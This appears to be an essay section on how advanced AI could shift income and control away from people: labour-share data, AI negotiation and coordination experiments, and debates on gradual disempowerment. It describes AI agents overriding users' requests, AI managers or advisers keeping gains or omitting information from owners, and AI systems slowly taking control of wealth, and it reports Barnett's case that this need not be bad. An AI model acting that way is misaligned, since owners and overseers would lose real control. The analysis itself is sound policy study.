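Spending on human services could support high wages even if workers received a small share of income. Suppose the economy grew a hundredfold and its owners spent 5 percent of their income on human services. If workers get about half of output today, they would receive ten times as much in total as they do now. But the owners would have to want that much human service, and some of these markets need very few people. Chess fans, for example, mostly watch a few dozen top players.

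Governments can also create demand for human work. Korinek and Stiglitz note that public policy largely determines how many teachers and nurses a country employs and what it pays them. Good jobs in public services would make it easier for people to refuse bad ones elsewhere. Restrepo, quoted in Fortune (2026), writes that much of today's work "may never be automated" because growth doesn't depend on it and computing power would have more important uses. But this protects people's jobs more than their bargaining power, since work that nobody bothers to automate may not pay much.

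The history of farming is encouraging in the long run. Around 40 percent of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2 percent do now. The earlier farm workers' descendants found better-paid work because factories and offices needed people for tasks machines couldn't do. Cheaper computing similarly benefited scarcer inputs, but human labour can gain in this way only while it is one of the scarcer inputs.

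The move off the farms could also be painful. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that farm innovation helped cause the Great Depression of the 1930s. Farmers produced more than people wanted to eat, so food prices and farm incomes fell, and farmers bought less from the cities. Many couldn't afford to move or retrain until the Second World War brought government spending and factory jobs. Most economists put more of the blame on monetary policy and bank failures, but the episode is still a warning that displaced workers may not be able to reach the new jobs.

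### How much has AI reduced workers' share so far?

American workers now get an unusually small share of the country's income. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of gross domestic income, the sum of all incomes earned in the country. The year is on track to be the only one since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

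A different measure covers only businesses outside farming and includes an estimate for the self-employed. It was 52.8 percent in the previous quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. The two figures can't be compared directly, so the gap between them doesn't show that workers' share fell three points in three months.

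Most of the decline came before today's AI. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) reports that the bureau's measure was 63.9 percent at the start of 2000, so it has since fallen by about 11 points. But a chart in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows it mostly between 54 and 57 percent since 2010, so at least seven of those points were lost before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

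*The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Liberty Street Economics, found that the labor share had fallen 1.6 points below its level before the pandemic. It fell almost another point in the latest quarter, for a total decline of about two and a half points that AI could plausibly have affected. AI's effect could be larger than that if the share would otherwise have risen, as it did late in economic expansions before 2000.

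The New York Fed economists think the recent fall in workers' share of income resembles earlier ones. Almost all of it came from workers getting a smaller share within industries, rather than from business moving to industries that employ few people. AI could still have contributed, because firms that replaced staff with AI would also reduce workers' share within their own industry. But the comparison covers only 2019 to 2024, before AI agents did much work.

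Other economists disagree about how much AI matters. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, attributes the productivity gains behind record profit margins to a decade of ordinary automation, cost-cutting and investment (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*). S&P Global (2026), by contrast, calls AI a leading contributor since the pandemic. It quotes an economist who says companies are spending heavily on data centres and the returns go largely to shareholders. If so, AI would be lowering workers' share of income by making some companies very profitable, whether or not it replaced any workers.

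Layoff figures suggest that AI is still directly replacing few workers. Employers blamed AI for 121,401 of the 617,189 job cuts they announced from January to October 2026, according to *聯準會：AI 投資推升經濟成長 恐加劇美國財富不均* (方, 2026). That is about a fifth of the cuts but fewer than one in a thousand American jobs. The figure for October was 1,265. Employers may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and the count leaves out people whom companies never hired.

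Michael Barr, a governor of the US central bank, said in November that there had been "relatively little displacement" so far, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). But he also saw signs that AI was replacing younger, less experienced workers in some sectors. AI has probably caused only a small part of the long decline in the labour share. Its effect on new hires may be larger, because beginners earn only a small part of total pay.

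### Whose agent gets the better deal?

People who lose power as workers might regain some as buyers. A shopping agent can compare far more shops than its user would, and it can haggle without tiring. Both abilities make it easier for the user to refuse a bad offer, although sellers can use agents too.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine AI models negotiate with one another over the prices of 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and property. The buyer's and seller's agents both received the retail price, but only the seller's agent received the wholesale cost. The buyer's agent had a budget, and the two could bargain for up to 30 rounds.

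The stronger models generally got better deals, as in Anthropic's office market. Three weaker models paid 1 to 2 percent more when buying from DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest models, than DeepSeek-R1 paid when buying from a copy of itself. When the weaker models were the sellers, they received 7 to 14 percent less. These percentages come from only 39 deals with an average price of about $1.4 million, so they mostly reflect property sales.

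A seller therefore had more to gain from a better model than a buyer did. A large shop can also spread the cost of a good model over thousands of sales, while many customers may use whatever free agent comes with their phone. Two percent of the price of a $30,000 car is $600.

Zhu and colleagues also found mistakes that would have cost users money. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, exceeded its budget about 12 percent of the time, while most of the stronger models did so less than 3 percent of the time. Some agents told the seller their budget and then paid more than the retail price. Agents with more to spend also haggled less, so rich users would have gotten smaller discounts. Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes, but a gap between good and bad agents could remain even if they all improved.

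### One agent each or one for everybody?

Giving everyone a personal agent doesn't necessarily help them as a group. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of personal agents with a single coordinator that served all the users. It tested up to five models in four settings where users had to share something limited, such as a computing budget or a clinic's appointments. The coordinator got better results for the group in all four. With Claude Opus 5 and a shared computing budget, for instance, the coordinator achieved 64 percent of the best possible result, compared with 30 percent for the team.

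The setting closest to shopping involved shared food orders and travel bookings. One user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the coordinator followed it about twice as often as the team did. At least one agent overrode the request in 65 to 77 percent of the team's attempts, depending on the model. The request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but that agent had often ordered before reading it.

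Some of these failures were easy to reduce. When Paliskara and colleagues blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 honoured the request in 73 percent of the attempts that had previously failed, compared with 46 percent when they reran those attempts unchanged. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the team's success rate above the coordinator's. Separate agents can therefore work well together if somebody designs good rules for them, but agents belonging to strangers on the open internet may have no rules in common.

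Relying on a few similar models creates another problem, because they can all make the same bad choice at once. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tested groups of 50 GPT agents that had to choose a road. A one-sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip made the agents crowd onto one road and leave the other nearly empty. Their average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any one agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching. In groups of 15 agents and five people, the agents averaged 80 minutes and the people 44.

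Something similar could happen if millions of shopping agents picked the same holiday flat or waited for the same sale. Agents from three companies already place most of the AI orders on Forter's network. A customer who ignored their agent's advice might get a better price, like the drivers who took the empty road.

But similar agents could also act together to buyers' advantage. A seller can ignore losing one customer, but not a coordinator that could take 100,000 customers elsewhere. Such a coordinator would be like a union for buyers, and is probably the best way for agents to increase consumers' power. Paliskara and colleagues didn't test this, since their agents shared resources with each other and didn't bargain with a seller.

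The company that ran such a coordinator would itself have a lot of power. If sellers paid it for orders, it could send all 100,000 customers to whichever shop paid most, and users might not notice a slightly worse price. To have some power over the agent as well as the shop, users would need to see who paid for the recommendation and be able to move to another agent without losing their records.

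Even a loyal and skilful agent can only stretch the money its user has. If an agent saved its user 10 percent on everything, that would make up for a pay cut of about 10 percent, but not for a fall in wages to 10 cents an hour. People who earned that little would have to get most of their spending money from the government or from assets they owned.

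## Would owning the capital keep people in control?

Many retired people live comfortably on shares in companies they don't help run. In the reassuring view of an AI economy, everybody could live this way by owning the machines that do the work. The podcaster Rob Wiblin points out that if people own and operate all the AI systems, they don't lose income overall, because they receive whatever the systems earn.

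But people can receive income from capital without controlling how it is used. A pensioner whose fund holds airline shares, for example, gets some of the profits but has no say over where the planes fly. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways that people could lose influence without any AI system seizing power. In "relative disempowerment", people stay rich or even get richer, but have less and less say in what the economy does. In "absolute disempowerment", they struggle to afford necessities even though the economy looks wealthy.

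### Millidge's five reasons

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2024 that people would probably lose their commanding position even if they owned everything at the start and nobody used force. He compared them to the landed aristocrats who owned most of the capital and dominated politics before the Industrial Revolution, yet lost their leading position within a century or two.

One of his five reasons is that the most valuable kinds of capital may change. Aristocrats owned farmland, but factories and railways came to earn much higher returns. Similarly, someone who owns a house and some supermarket shares may own very little of an economy of robot factories. Trammell and Patel note that property makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and an ordinary house can't be used to make robots or chips.

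Owners could try to protect themselves by buying a little of everything, but Millidge doubts that they can. An index fund buys shares in companies already on the stock market, while much of the growth in an economic revolution comes from new firms. Some new firms hardly need outside investors. Many early industrialists borrowed enough for one mill or mine and paid for expansion out of profits. According to Trammell and Patel, private firms held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and now hold 19 percent. They add that AI might reduce this problem by making it easier to value private firms and pool small savings.

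Even the owner of the right asset may not collect everything it earns. A landlord knew roughly what a field would yield, so he could charge a tenant farmer nearly all the surplus. He knew much less about what a factory on the same field would earn. Suppose the field produced a £100 surplus each year as a farm and £1,000 as a factory site. A landlord who had to guess, or to compete with other landlords, might charge £150, and the industrialist would keep £850. Millidge expects AI agents to keep part of the gains from new businesses in the same way, because they would understand those businesses better than the owners would.

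Fast growth makes such losses more serious. Unless the existing owners receive all of the new wealth, their share of the total falls even while they get richer, and it falls sooner if the economy grows quickly.

Millidge's remaining reason is that managers know more than owners. Somebody with a small stake in each of 500 companies has little incentive to study any of them, while each company's managers work on it all day and control most of the information about it. He thinks ownership mainly protects investors from the worst abuses. AI managers would be faster and perhaps much cleverer than the shareholders, so people could lose practical control long before they lost their shares.

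This seems to me the most worrying of the five, because it could happen without any AI system owning anything. Owners could use AI too, though. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes replying to Kulveit and colleagues, predicts that AI systems will invest on people's behalf. Shareholders with loyal AI advisers would be more like aristocrats with loyal industrialists working for them. But it would be hard to check that the advisers are loyal. Somebody who can't follow a company's accounts probably can't tell whether the AI system explaining them is leaving something out.

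### Where the aristocrats' power went

The British aristocracy declined more slowly than the comparison suggests. The historian W. D. Rubinstein found that landowners made up more than half of the very richest people in Britain until about the 1880s, roughly a century after the first large cotton mills. Many of them profited from industry. The Duke of Bridgewater opened a canal in 1761 to carry coal from his own mines to Manchester. Families that owned the land under central London are still among the richest in the country.

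Cheap American grain and political reform later hurt the aristocrats badly. The grain pushed down farm rents from the 1870s. Most men had the vote by 1884, Parliament brought in a heavier tax on inherited estates in 1894, and the House of Lords lost its power to block most laws in 1911. Millidge's account fits the fall in rents better than the taxes, because the aristocrats lost part of their wealth to taxes as a result of having already lost much of their control over the state.

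Their power also passed to industrialists, salaried managers and eventually ordinary voters, so humanity as a whole lost none of it. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, mentions a similar case in Japan, where the samurai's swordsmanship became useless against conscripted peasants with rifles, but the new army still needed the peasants. These cases are good evidence that a ruling class can own nearly everything and still lose its position, but they can't show that machines might take its place.

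### What a leak would do to the human share

Millidge's argument about dilution is easy to put into numbers. Suppose that people own everything at first, that all capital earns the same return, and that everyone reinvests everything. A fraction *ℓ* of the new wealth from people's capital leaks to AI systems, which keep all the new wealth from their own. Each time total wealth doubles, people's wealth grows by a factor of 2 − *ℓ*, so their share of the total is multiplied by

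1 − *ℓ*/2.

| Leak | Doublings until people own half | Time if wealth doubles every year | Time if wealth doubles every 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 138 years | About 3,500 years |
| 5% | 27 | 27 years | About 680 years |
| 20% | 6.6 | 6.6 years | About 160 years |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 years | About 60 years |

The size of the leak therefore strongly affects how long it takes for people's share of total wealth to fall to half. If leaked wealth started earning returns for the AI systems at once, this would take 100 doublings with a 1 percent leak and five with a 20 percent leak. People would still be getting richer. If leaked wealth earned returns for the AI systems only from the next doubling, a 20 percent leak would leave people with about 48 times their original wealth by the time they owned only half of the total.

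Millidge thinks that established owners probably get less than half of the new value in today's economy. The rest goes to founders, employees and other newcomers, nearly all of whom are human. His figure therefore describes value moving between people and is a poor guide to how much would go to machines, even though it resembles the bottom row.

Wealth can pass from people to AI systems only if those systems can own it, which the law doesn't currently allow. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that competition is unlikely to change this, because an owner can let an AI system invest unsupervised and still keep the profits. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition among copies could push those wages down to little more than the cost of the computing they use.

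The notes also suggest taxing AI income at more than 50 percent. If a government took half of everything AI systems gained and gave it to people, a 20 percent leak would never push the human share below about 83 percent. But the tax would miss wealth that a person owns on paper and an AI system controls. Official figures would count this wealth as belonging to people, and the owner might not notice anything wrong until he tried to spend it.

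### Human owners, but very few of them

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel assume that people keep owning the capital and ask which people will own it. They start from economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was mostly wrong about the past. A worker with two hands gets little use from a third hammer, so as the rich bought more equipment, each extra piece earned less and the workers who used it became more valuable. Robots that could use the extra hammers would remove this limit on the concentration of wealth.

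Wealth is already far more unequal than income. Trammell and Patel put the US Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth, and estimate it to be above 0.9 for stock market shares. The richest 1 percent of Americans own 54 percent of the shares that households hold, and the poorer half own 1 percent. If all income came from those shares, the average person in the poorer half would get a fiftieth of the average income. In an economy 100 times as large, with the same population, that would be twice today's average. But about 42 percent of Americans own no shares and would get nothing.

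Countries could be left behind too. Poor countries have caught up partly by giving their workers better machines, and Trammell and Patel expect this to stop helping once machines can run without workers. A country's income would then depend mostly on how much capital its people owned at the start.

Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, doubts that owning the capital would matter much. He asks why people should care who owns the robots if robots can make everything for everyone. He also finds it odd to imagine that AI this capable would still be under human control and obey the property law of 2025. The first objection assumes that people would live well whoever owned the robots, but the second raises the possibility that nobody would respect that ownership.

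In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi says that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their assumptions, but that they assume away the main problem by leaving people in charge of the capital. If AI systems could own property, he expects they would end up with all of it, because they would be the best investors. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who compares relying on human property law to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card and waving it at the sea. Zvi isn't much troubled by inequality itself, and would happily live in great comfort while somebody else owned a galaxy, provided the comfort was secure.

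Trammell and Patel's argument is conditional, so these objections don't refute it, but they do show how much it leaves out. Even if its assumptions hold, only a few very rich people would keep control, and everyone else would depend on them or on the state.

### Do governments need their people?

Owners also depend on the state, because courts and police enforce their property rights. States protect ordinary people partly because they vote, but Kulveit and colleagues think a less visible reason may matter more. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. This need gave governments a reason to build schools and extend political rights. It also limits dictators, because soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

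AI could weaken all of these ties at about the same time. A government that taxed automated companies would depend less on its citizens' work, and automated police would make it depend less on their obedience. Redistribution might make matters worse in one respect. The state now depends on taxpayers for money, but if it taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, citizens would depend on the state for money instead. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people would solve their economic problem by relying on a government with less reason to listen to them.

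Oil states are the usual comparison. Binder writes that full automation "could make every state a petrostate", because rulers funded by oil can ignore the public. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the AI version the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse.

*Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, exaggerates when it says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Many Venezuelans are very poor, but most Saudi and Omani citizens aren't. Gulf governments share much of their oil money through public jobs and services but give citizens little power to replace them. The Gulf states are therefore a better warning for the owners of an AI economy, who could live comfortably without having any say in how it is run.

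Norway is the obvious counterexample. It was already a stable democracy when oil companies made their first big find there in 1969, and it put much of the money into a public fund and stayed democratic. Having democracy before oil probably helped. But Norwegians also kept working and paying taxes, so their government still needed them. Norway is therefore not evidence of what would happen if a government no longer needed its people.

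*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts much of this but draws a different conclusion. It expects power to concentrate among company executives, officials and large shareholders, and sees no reason for those people to lose it too, unless the AI systems are working against them. The group would be small enough to reach agreements, and its members could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control. The notes guess that a world where AI does what its developers want and everyone still loses power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration or a catastrophe from AI that doesn't do what its developers want. Even if that guess is right, extreme concentration would leave people outside the small group with little power.

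Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive because people can have power by being able to disrupt an economy, as well as by being necessary to it. They compare this to people going to the gym now that physical work no longer keeps them fit. In a comment on their essay, Kulveit replies that threats of violence mostly endanger other people, and that they endanger a state less the more it runs on machines. He adds that a state that took the threats seriously would have a reason to want fewer people around. His reply is persuasive, and a political system that relied on its citizens' ability to do terrible damage would be very bad even if it worked.

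The sociological objection is stronger. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming that every feedback makes things worse and almost nobody fights back. Real societies have interpreted, resisted and redirected new technologies, and he expects serious conflict over AI, perhaps before the most advanced systems arrive. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but they expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. Both could be right at different times, since opposition has the best chance while strikes still hurt companies and governments still need taxpayers.

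Giving everyone a loyal AI representative would help, but perhaps not enough. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* points out that companies and states pursue their own aims and would get AI too. A citizen with a very good AI lawyer might be in no better position than before against a ministry that has a million of them.

### Would a smaller share be so bad?

Matthew Barnett, who co-founded Mechanize to automate work, argues that a peaceful decline in the human share need not be bad. Individual aristocrats often lived better after the Industrial Revolution, even as their class lost its dominance, and most other people gained a great deal. People could similarly grow richer by trading with AI systems that owned more and more. Barnett also thinks some AI systems may deserve moral consideration, in which case their gains would count too. He compares AI systems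 to children who grow up and pursue their own goals.

One view is that once machines did everything better, people would still have their property to trade, as retired people do now. The law would protect that property, on this view, because people already don't usually expect the rest of humanity to rob them, even though it is far stronger than any one person.

Owning a share of the capital works best for things that machines can make more of. If people owned a tenth of an economy that had grown a thousandfold, they could buy 100 times as many manufactured goods as before. But land doesn't grow with the economy. If it went to whoever could pay most, people with a tenth of the wealth could afford only about a tenth of the land. The law is also a weaker protection than Barnett's comparison suggests, because people who respect one another's property generally expect to need the same protection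 themselves, and very powerful AI systems might not expect to need it.

Barnett's moral argument depends on whether AI systems have experiences or interests that matter, which nobody knows. If they don't, people would have handed most of the world's resources to something that can't benefit from them. But Barnett is right that a fall in people's share doesn't by itself prove that anyone has been harmed. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that letting AI make decisions can increase people's control, if the AI understands what they want and is better than they are at getting it.

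### Making ownership count

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats a loss of human influence as permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain it. It warns that people could keep formal authority after losing real influence. To avoid this, owners need rights they can use in practice.

Shareholders traditionally control a company by voting, but many have few votes that matter. Mark Zuckerberg owns less than a sixth of Meta's shares but controls a majority of its votes. People who invest through index funds usually leave the voting to the fund's managers. In 2025 the United States created investment accounts for children, with $1,000 from the government for each child born from 2025 to 2028. The money goes into funds that track American shares, so the accounts spread ownership a little but give the children almost no control over the companies.

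A public stake can have the same weakness. When the US government took almost 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, it got no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. Trammell and Patel cite a more ambitious proposal from the same year. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested merging the leading AI projects into one or a few giant companies that would sell shares to the public and be regulated like utilities. More people could then share in AI's profits, but it would matter even more who runs those companies, so the voting rules would need as much attention as the shares.

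Audits would have to cover decisions as well as money. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how many major corporate decisions are made mostly by AI systems and how much those systems spend without supervision. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a legal form called an "A-corp", a company that AI runs and people own. This form would give each group of AI agents an identifiable owner, and the paper argues that human owners wouldn't willingly let an AI system spend the company's assets on the system's own goals. But owners would have to notice such spending to stop it, so an A-corp would also need audits.

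Taxes don't require owners to understand a company. Among the American proposals that Fortune (2026) describes, John Arnold and Mark Cuban suggest taxing labour less than capital or taxing computing, Sam Altman and Vinod Khosla suggest large tax cuts for workers, and Elizabeth Warren suggests a wealth tax. *Position* favours a tax on tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. It argues that governments should pass the tax soon, before they lose their reasons to care about citizens, and Norway's example gives this some support.

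Trammell and Patel want a steep, worldwide tax on capital, with especially high rates on large inheritances. They admit it would slow growth and be very hard to enforce. If capital earned 5 percent a year, investors who sent all their new money to a low-tax country would need about a decade to have twice as much there as in a high-tax one. If it earned 100 percent, they would need at most a year. A land tax avoids this problem, but natural resources earn only about 5 percent of world income.

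Albrecht objects that a capital tax could hurt the people it is supposed to help. If savers require a certain return after tax, a tax makes them invest less, which leaves workers with less equipment and lower wages. This is a good argument against a heavy tax while most people live on wages, but it becomes much weaker if they stop doing so. Governments could prepare for that change by introducing the tax early at a low rate and raising it as labour's share of income fell.

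Requiring human approval is the most direct measure, but also the easiest to turn into a formality. Millidge would require people to be able to check and control AI systems, and would forbid systems that can copy themselves, trade and pay their own way without human supervision. Kulveit and colleagues suggest mandatory oversight of critical decisions and limits on what AI systems may own. But they regard such rules mainly as stopgaps, because the more profit a rule costs, the more companies and countries gain by evading it.

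An owner who had to approve 1,000 purchases a day would soon approve them all without looking, which is a reason to ask for her approval rarely. She could give proper attention to a few decisions each year that would be hard to undo, such as moving the company's assets abroad, ending payments to shareholders or giving an AI system the power to change the company's rules.
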